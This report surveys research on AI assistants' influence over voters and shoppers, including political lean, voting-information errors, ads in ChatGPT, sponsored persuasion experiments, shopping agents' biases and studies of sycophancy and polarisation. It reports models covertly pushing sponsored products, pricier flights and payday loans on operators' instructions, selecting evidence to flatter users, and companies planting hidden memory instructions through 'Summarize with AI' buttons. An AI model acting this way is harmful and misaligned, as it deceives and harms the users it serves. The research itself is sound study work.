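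The political lean of a model's general answers does not show which party it will recommend to a particular voter. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested this in Denmark in February and March 2026, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). When the models answered a Danish election questionnaire, their own answers all placed them in the centre or to the left of it. The researchers then invented voters from real candidates' answers to the questionnaire and asked the models which party each voter should choose.

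The models far too often recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. These three parties are all on the centre-right or right, so the right as a whole lost out, although Liberal Alliance gained. Real voters hold less consistent views than candidates do, and the models might treat voters differently.

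These audits measured the models' answers but not whether those answers influenced anyone. Researchers at the University of Washington tested for such influence by having Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with the help of a liberal, conservative or unmodified version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties who used a biased version moved towards its views. However, the researchers had added those biases deliberately, and a model's ordinary bias may be milder.

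A general political lean, unlike a hidden campaign on one policy, can affect an assistant's answers whenever someone asks about public affairs. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 5.75%, or roughly one in seventeen, touched on politics, public policy or social issues. By comparison, the assistant in their own experiment brought up basic income in about one conversation in thirty.

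### Voters who asked for help in 2026

The same analysis found that 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, or roughly 25 conversations out of 250,000. Earlier in the year, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, found similarly little interest. In Claude data from April and May, politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, and only 3% of these ended in advice or a recommendation. Interest rises near elections. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of political conversations grew by about 20% relative to states that voted later.

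Political use looks rarer than it is when measured as a share of conversations, because frequent users have hundreds of conversations about other things. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, only 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, but that was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people, or about one for every two. These people were more politically engaged than most voters. For the general population, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, 8% of whom were using chatbots for information about the elections. In a poll described in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 planned to ask chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65.

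Some of these conversations were long and consequential. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginian, Adam Johnson, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Claude was more direct with a Democrat in Los Angeles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She told Claude she wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two in the mayoral primary, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

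It is unclear how easily such answers change votes, but if assistants swayed any in 2026, they probably did so near the bottom of the ballot. Velez and colleagues expect little movement, because people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be politically engaged and set in their opinions. That is plausible for a Senate race, but even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates for county council, and voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for lesser races with thin news coverage. In the laboratory, too, people's views shifted most on a ballot measure they had no strong opinion about.

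An assistant's wrong information can also stop someone from voting, even if it doesn't change their views. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR investigation that drew on a study of seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pressed. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

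The errors about voting procedures are easier to fix than a political lean, because officials publish the correct answers. By 20 October OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to data that Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

NOTUS reported that six months before the election, most campaign operatives in both parties did not know how an assistant would answer if asked whom to vote for. Some began trying to influence the answers through the web pages that assistants search. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found chatbots mostly cited news coverage, but also drew on explainers, party platforms and campaign websites. It advised campaigns to publish clearer pages on specific issues. Such pages give a campaign some influence over what an assistant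 tells people without access to its system prompt. The eight-week experiment did not test this kind of influence.

### Campaigns with bots of their own

Campaigns can also bypass the popular assistants and use a bot to text voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the bot takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty in the first half of 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

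Such a bot has neither the user's history nor their daily attention, so most people don't reply to it. Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political told NPR that about 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. A million contacts would therefore produce 5,000 to 20,000 long conversations. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, each model appeared to shift stated voting intentions by about 1.5 percentage points. If long text exchanges worked as well, they would gain a campaign roughly 75 to 300 votes per million contacts, before any of the effect faded. The gain could be several times higher in a less familiar contest, and reminding supporters to vote might add more.

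Campaigns buy the bots both to persuade voters and to record what each voter cares about, which they can use in later messages. By July, Vector Political had sent two and a half million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, far more than volunteers could easily manage.

Voters do not always know that they are talking to a machine. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose this in the first message. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, and that a disclaimer would help but defeat the original purpose of such texting. Disclosure might also make the bots less effective. Orchinik and Rand's warning about persuasion roughly halved the change in opinion, although it was more explicit than a statement that the sender is a bot.

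OpenAI prohibits political advertising in ChatGPT and does not allow its products to be used for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns can still use its tools for internal work such as planning and translation. A campaign that wants a persuasive bot can use an openly available model, which OpenAI's rules do not cover.

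## Commercial steering in recommendations and purchases

People ask assistants what to buy, so a seller rarely has to wait for a chance to influence them through one, whereas an assistant with a hidden political aim has to wait for its subject to come up. People may also buy within minutes, so the influence hardly needs to last. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30–45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

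Businesses can influence what people buy through an AI assistant in three ways. An advertiser can buy space beside the assistant's answer. A sponsor can pay to have the answer itself favour its product. When the assistant does the shopping, marketplaces and sellers can arrange their pages so that it picks what they want to sell.

### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first only to logged-in adults in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. Someone asking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Users can limit this personalisation, and those on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. At launch, OpenAI excluded users it believed to be under 18 and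 did not show ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system chooses an ad:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses both to find ads that might fit.
2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates.
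3. Filters remove ads that are irrelevant, break the rules, repeat one another or have used up their budget.
4. An auction settles which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. ChatGPT shows the ad below its reply, with a neutral introduction that another model has written.

According to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026), ChatGPT advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but cannot see the search queries. OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts.

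OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The advertising models and code are separate from those that produce the replies, so the model answering a question about mattresses should not have access to mattress companies' bids. This rules out the most direct form of influence, but OpenAI could still train ChatGPT in ways that suit advertisers, for instance by rewarding answers that keep people comparing products. Outsiders could ask the same shopping questions with ads on and off and count how often the answers mention advertisers, though this test would miss any slant present in both cases.

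OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. By 31 August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That rate is recent income projected over a full year, and The Daily Upside points out that in April OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By 21 October more than 100,000 had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

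More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so $1 billion a year in ad revenue is only about a dollar per user. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to make its ads more effective. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as sales, so OpenAI earns more when users act on the ads.

In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) called the first ads "harmless enough" and compared them to the modest early ads of Google and Facebook. But he noted that OpenAI's promises came with a plan to develop new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. Several new formats have followed. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) presents picture ads that can appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announces a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking an ad.

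Sponsored Agents are the larger change because a user can click on an ad and talk with a model acting on a seller's behalf, even if ChatGPT's own answers remain independent. The ad is at least labelled, and the user chooses to click on it.

Little public evidence shows how the ads affect what people buy. OpenAI reports that its measures of trust have not fallen and that users rarely dismiss ads. It also mentions an online shop whose campaigns brought in three times what they cost. Some of the shop's customers might have bought anyway, so the figure does not show how many sales the ads caused.

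### A sponsor's interest inside the answer

Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when the assistant itself promotes products. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $3 and $10. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were on average as good as the others, and a person choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

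One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. People in the other four groups each talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which showed its suggestions in a row with sponsored books first. In one of these groups, the model described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

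| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Active persuasion that the model was told to conceal | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chat with neutral descriptions did not differ reliably from search. Almost all the effect came from the instruction to persuade, which the five models followed about equally well. The experiment therefore measures what an assistant's operator could achieve by adding a few sentences to the system prompt telling the model to persuade. OpenAI says it does not do this in ChatGPT.

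Concealment made the model less persuasive. Open persuasion raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book to 41 points above chance, while concealed persuasion raised it to about 21 points above. The concealed version still worked far better than the hidden campaign for or against basic income, which barely moved opinions in eight weeks. The participants had come to choose a book, so the model could promote a sponsored one in every conversation, and most of them probably had no firm preference.

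The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Most people scored zero, because only 22% of those who faced open persuasion and 15% of those who faced concealed persuasion reported any bias. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books were promoted. In the open version, 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

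The models rarely relied on lies, and fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The models praised sponsored books lavishly, related them to the reader's tastes and used 67 more words on average to describe them. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics correlated most strongly with people choosing a sponsored book. The correlation doesn't show that the tactics caused those choices, because the models chose when to use each one. But it suggests that an audit that checks only claims about the sponsor's product would miss much of the steering, since assistants also steer people by how they describe competing products.

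### Why the labels did little

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the notice in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, which warned that a chatbot can present information selectively, roughly halved political persuasion. A "Sponsored" label shows which product someone paid to promote, but not that the lukewarm description of the next book is part of the promotion. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

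People may also have seen the label and not minded. To find out how much participants valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share fell by 3 points in the neutral chat group and hardly at all in the search group.

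The equal rates are weaker evidence that the models had created genuine conviction than Salvi and colleagues suggest. In every group, most people preferred one dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that they cared little about any of the books. People are probably easier to steer when they care so little about the choice. The participants did believe the choice was real, because the researchers discovered only after collecting the data that they could not deliver the e-books. The researchers paid out each book's price instead.

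The effect per conversation might be smaller in an experiment on laptops or pensions, because people would check more carefully, but each successful sale would cost the buyer more. A real sponsor would also promote its product to the people most likely to want it, which random assignment prevented in this experiment.

### Expensive flights and payday loans

A sponsored book was no worse than the others on average, but *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which the sponsor's product was clearly worse for the user. Wu and colleagues had designed the tests and run them on 23 models. Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated them on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The tests had no human participants; the researchers wrote the users' messages, and another model classified the replies.

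In the main test, the model was deployed as a travel site's assistant, with a system prompt that gently encouraged it to favour three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 and another on a similar schedule for $500–700. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. These rates are uncertain, because the average rose to 65% and 71% when two other models classified the same replies.

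With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points, while raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7. The model may have treated richer users as less sensitive to price, but they still pay more for the same trip. An assistant connected to a user's bank account could see their wealth without being told.

The researchers also told models to promote payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe financial distress. The two OpenAI models mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96%. These counts come from a keyword search, so they may include warnings, but a check of 30 replies suggested that very few of the mentions were. Here, too, the models followed an operator's instruction despite the harm to the user.

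Maier and colleagues then added one sentence to the user's message about the flights. The most effective sentence asked for a neutral table of every flight, followed by the cheapest acceptable choice. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open models and from 53% to zero among the OpenAI models. A system prompt that told GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%.

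The table itself may have contributed little. A different sentence, which asked for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table, cut the rate to 2.4%. Both sentences gave the model a rule that left it no room to favour a sponsor. Users can state such a rule for flights, where the choice depends mostly on price, but it is harder to state one for a good novel, a therapist or a sofa. The remedy also requires the assistant to have all the options, as it did here, because it can't list a cheap airline that the operator has left out.

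### Assistants that do the shopping

An assistant that buys for its user reads the shop's page, so the shop's layout and labels can affect its choice. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES to measure this. It showed an agent eight products from one of eight categories, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and tags. The agent had to pick one product for a typical person with no particular requirements.

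Because the position and tags were random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each. The table shows the estimated effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for position are calculated from the same estimates, for a move from the bottom row to the top.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
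| "Overall Pick" tag from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move to the top row | about 27% | about 24% | about 14% |

All three agents were slightly less likely to choose a product marked "Sponsored", but sellers who pay for sponsorship usually get a better position along with the tag. If a seller paid to move a product from the bottom row to the top, Claude would choose it about 25% of the time instead of 10%, despite the tag. Gemini would choose it almost no more often than before. The shop's own "Overall Pick" tag helped a product about as much as a sponsored place in the top row with Claude and GPT-4.1, and far more with Gemini. A seller with the "Overall Pick" tag could charge 65% to 138% more, depending on the agent, without losing sales.

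The agents responded sensibly to prices and ratings, though they made mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Telling agents to ignore a product's position, or replacing the web page with a plain list of product data, hardly reduced the effect of position. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's endorsement, but position still had some effect. An assistant that knows its user's priorities might therefore resist endorsements better than these agents did.

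These models date from mid-2025, and their particular preferences have probably changed. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. For a seller, such an update is like thousands of customers suddenly changing their tastes. Human shoppers also favour the top of a page and trust endorsements, but they differ from one another. If millions of people use the same assistant, a seller who discovers its preferences can exploit all those users at once.

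### A market that learns the agents' weaknesses

Nobody would have to understand these preferences to profit from them. A marketplace can try different rankings and keep the one that earns most, and a seller can do the same with product descriptions. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated what happens when both do this. The simulation has one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent, which gives each product a score:

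U = αq − βp + B

Here q is the product's quality and p its price. The weights α and β determine how much the agent cares about each, and Affonso sets them to 0.15 and 0.30. B is the sum of the agent's biases. A place among the top three adds 0.90 and first place another 0.40. An endorsement from the platform adds 1.20, and a "Sponsored" label subtracts 0.35. Manipulative wording adds up to 1.50, with more effect in prominent positions, and a decoy (a worse product placed nearby for contrast) adds 0.40. The agent then chooses product i with a probability that rises with its score:

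P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / sum of exp(U) over all products

The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. Together, quality and price put the best product's score only about 0.05 above the worst's, while first place adds 1.30. If all else is equal, the agent is about three and a half times as likely to choose the worst product in first place as the best product in fourth.

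Over 20,000 rounds, the platform learns how much weight to give sellers' bids when it ranks products, and the sellers learn how much to bid and how far to manipulate their descriptions. They never communicate. Affonso measures the consumer's benefit as quality minus price:

| Who learns | Consumer's average benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, honest sellers) | 0.303 | – |
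| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects added up, consumers would lose 17.4%, less than half of their actual loss. The loss is larger because the effect of sellers' tactics depends on how the platform ranks products. When it ranks by quality, better sellers earn more per sale, can afford more persuasive descriptions, and win more often. Once it ranks only by bids, a poor product can buy a prominent place, where manipulative wording works best. When Affonso fixed the ranking rule in advance, sellers' tactics helped consumers even with two-thirds of the weight on bids, and did severe harm only when quality had no weight.

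Several assumptions make the harm look worse than it might be. The platform earns money only from the winning seller's bid and loses nothing when customers are disappointed, because they cannot leave. Sellers cannot cut their prices to compete. The agent never improves, although its developer would have reason to correct it if users complained.

The choice of baseline matters even more. With these weights, an agent free of all biases would choose almost at random, and its users would average a benefit of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they get when the platform and sellers are both exploiting a biased agent. In the honest market, consumers do well because the agent follows a ranking that happens to be good. So the simulation mainly describes an agent that can barely judge products and relies on the platform to do it. Such an agent would need to get better at comparing quality and price,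 and removing its preference for the top of the page would not help it much. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together fell by nearly half.

Asking users to approve each purchase protects them only partly. In a version of the simulation where consumers overrode half of the agent's choices, they still lost 15%. A real user who sees one proposed purchase and a button to approve it would probably override far fewer.

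### Sellers who write for the assistant

Sellers can also influence an assistant without paying anyone. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales figures from their mock shop and asked it to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a quarter produced large gains, and one iPhone case's share rose by 23.6 points with Gemini.

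A clearer product description may benefit shoppers by helping an assistant find a suitable product, but it becomes manipulation when it contains instructions to the assistant that the user does not see. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary companies were giving assistants such instructions through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten prompt that asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

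The count covers only attempts, so it does not show how many assistants stored the instruction or how many purchases changed. Planting a memory is attractive to companies seeking customers because a stored instruction could affect recommendations for months, whereas an advertiser has to win a new auction for every ad. Users can check their assistant's saved memories for companies they do not remember praising, but few are likely to do so regularly. Criminals can use similar hidden instructions to steal.

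### What consumer law can reach

Consumer law in the United States and the European Union already covers much of this conduct, mainly by requiring disclosure. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosure of payments and other material connections. In 2023 its staff warned that people should know when an AI product steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship. Since 2022 EU law has banned search results that hide paid placement. The law's definition of ranking applies regardless of the technology used to present products, so it plausibly covers an assistant's list of recommendations.

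Under these rules, an operator that secretly sold places in its answers would take a serious legal risk. But the experiment with books suggests that an operator could comply by disclosing its sponsors and still keep most of the effect on what people choose. When the persuasion was labelled, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 40.7% when the model concealed it.

The EU's AI Act goes further and prohibits some manipulative techniques even if the company discloses them. The ban applies only where the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Recommending a payday loan to someone in financial distress might meet that threshold, but recommending an unwanted novel would not. Both jurisdictions also prohibit fake reviews. That matters more when agents do the shopping, because in the ACES experiment a rating a tenth of a star higher let sellers raise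 prices by a quarter to two-thirds without losing sales.

Affonso argues that competition law would not cover the joint exploitation in the simulation, because the platform and sellers never agree on anything. That is true of the rules against collusion, but a dominant company can also break competition law by acting alone. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over rivals in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. A dominant marketplace that misused its rankings could face a similar case, though the Google investigation took seven years.

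Salvi and colleagues suggest that companies be required to keep recommendations separate from commercial aims, and that independent auditors inspect system prompts. OpenAI says it already keeps the two separate in ChatGPT, so a legal duty would let a regulator enforce that promise. Auditors would also need to test the model's answers, since a company can use post-training to make a model favour a product without mentioning it in the system prompt.

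## Whether assistants push political groups apart

The way assistants ordinarily answer could move political groups further apart in their opinions (issue polarisation) or make them dislike each other more (affective polarisation), even if no operator has a political aim. It could also reduce either kind of polarisation.

Sycophancy would push political groups apart. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control each ask an assistant about it, and it tells both that they have a point, both will leave more certain of their views. But developers train their models on much the same text, so the two might also hear roughly the same moderate account, which would bring them closer together. An assistant can do both in one conversation, so the net effect depends on which influence is stronger.

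### How agreement raises confidence without adding knowledge

Sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, as Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show. Their imagined user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here p(h | d₀) is how probable the user considers hypothesis h given what they already know (d₀), and p(d₁ | h) is how probable the new evidence d₁ would be if h were true. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

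The rule leads towards the truth if d₁ is a fair sample of the world. But suppose the user tells the assistant that they favour hypothesis h*, and the assistant supplies the kind of evidence one would expect if h* were true. The user mistakes this for a fair sample and updates by the same rule.

In a simple example, two neighbours, Anna and Ben, disagree about whether rent caps help tenants. If caps help, 70% of studies will find a benefit, and if they don't, 30% will. Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that caps help, and Ben thinks the chance is 40%. Each tells an assistant their view and sees ten studies.

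Anna's assistant picks seven favourable studies and three unfavourable ones. Each favourable study multiplies her odds by 7/3 and each unfavourable one divides them by 7/3, so the net effect is to multiply them by 7/3 four times. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 1 (60%) to about 44 to 1 (98%). Ben's assistant picks three favourable studies and seven unfavourable ones, and he falls from 40% to 2%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 96.

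Now suppose caps do help, and both neighbours see the same fair sample of seven favourable and three unfavourable studies. Anna again reaches 98%, but Ben reaches 95%. Anna's conversation is identical in the two cases, so she cannot tell from it whether she has learned something or the assistant has humoured her.

With the sycophantic assistants, the neighbours' average belief is 50% both before and after. Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. If people voice hypotheses in proportion to how probable they find them, then averaged over everything the assistant might show them,

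average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The mix of evidence the assistant gives people then exactly matches what they already expected, so on average they learn nothing from it. Individuals become more certain, but the population as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

The researchers tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and got another sequence from GPT-5.1. All the sequences were meant to fit the true rule, but the researchers varied how the model chose them for each group.

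| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

By default, the model behaved much as it did when told to confirm people's guesses. It could confirm a wrong guess without lying, because 8-10-12 does fit the rule. But it never offered a sequence such as 2-8-14, which would have exposed the mistake.

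The experiment had no group working without AI, so it compares ways of choosing evidence but does not measure the effect of using an assistant. The fall in confidence among people given random sequences is also less certain than it looks, because 16% of them never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. Most importantly for polarisation, everyone started from the same three numbers and had no stake in the answer. Batista and Griffiths don't know whether the effect would be weaker in politics because people hold firmer views, or stronger because developers train models to avoid giving offence.

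### Political opinions after agreeable conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 Americans, on how sycophantic chatbots affect political opinions. In the first, people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that was told to affirm their view, told to question it, or given no instructions. A control group discussed cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026).

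*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that agreeable chatbots made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while disagreeable ones made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, but they came from one short conversation about subjects on which most Americans made up their minds long ago.

The third experiment separated the effects of flattery and facts by instructing some chatbots to validate or challenge people without giving any information. These agreeable and disagreeable chatbots did not differ in their effect on how extreme people's views were. One-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. This fits the Bayesian account, in which polarisation comes from the selection of evidence and not from praise. An assistant that stopped flattering its users but still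 picked facts to suit them would polarise them just as much, though they would enjoy using it less.

GPT-4o without instructions, the most relevant case for everyday use, did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The experiments therefore show the effect of telling a model to agree, but give little evidence that ordinary assistants agree strongly enough to have the same effect.

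### Sycophantic advice that narrowed the gap

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured the gap between opposing groups directly. The study gave 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser, and whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which had been told their leaning.

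The AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the person's side. Yet the conversations narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Counting only changes that were at least marginally significant, the gap narrowed in ten of the 30 tasks and widened in one. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

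A second version of the AI had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning, and the bias rose from 29 to 59 points. This version narrowed the gap between opposing groups less than the first did, but the groups still ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone.

Two differences from the Bayesian model probably explain this. Anna's assistant chose all its evidence to suit her hypothesis, whereas a real one still devotes more than a third of its points to the other side, and some of these will be new to the user. In the model, users also take the evidence at face value, but someone who knows that the assistant sides with everybody can discount the agreement and pay attention to the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann favour this explanation. Their finding that opinions converged less among people who seldom use AI supports it, since these people may not yet expect the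 flattery.

Most of the tasks were not tied to a political party, though. Few people have a lifelong opinion about how to split a prize, so they can take advice on it without feeling disloyal to their side. The experiment shows that sycophancy does not generally drive decisions apart, but it does not show what happens on issues like abortion or immigration after months of conversations.

### The pull towards the middle

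The best-known case for common sources is Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which the Financial Times published in March 2026. As quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), Burn-Murdoch argues that the printing press and TikTok let more people publish and amplified radical voices, while radio and television favoured elites and experts. He groups chatbots with radio and television.

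To test this, Burn-Murdoch used survey data on Americans' political views to simulate conversations about policy and society. Grok steered the conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All four drew hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions. He reports that this held even when the chatbots knew the user's politics, and after accounting for partisans choosing different chatbots.

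The main objection is that no person's opinion was measured. In UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch points out that the "users" were themselves language models, and that Burn-Murdoch calculated their new opinions with a fixed formula:

new view = 0.8 × old view + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

According to Rosen-Birch, the article justified the 20% weight by citing a study in which researchers instructed models to persuade people. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, and many users are not open to persuasion.

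The formula also determines much of the result in advance. If two users start at 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale and the chatbot answers 50 to both, they move to 26 and 74, and the gap shrinks from 60 to 48. If the chatbot repeats each user's view back, the gap stays at 60. The gap can grow only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users' views. But Anna and Ben moved apart after receiving evidence that merely matched what they believed, and an average of the old view and the answer cannot represent that kind of change.

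Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That goes too far, because Burn-Murdoch did check how the chatbots answered when they knew a user's politics. The analysis still suggests that chatbots tell people on the left and right things that are closer together than those people's own views, but it doesn't establish whether people then change their views.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of that year's Swedish election, supports the idea that models resemble one another. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took fairly similar positions. GPT differed mainly in being more neutral, and Grok differed on several questions about migration, crime and gender. The models' output tended towards the position of the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though Grok's was tied between the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates. The middle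 to which assistants draw people may therefore be the biggest party's position, which is not necessarily what experts think.

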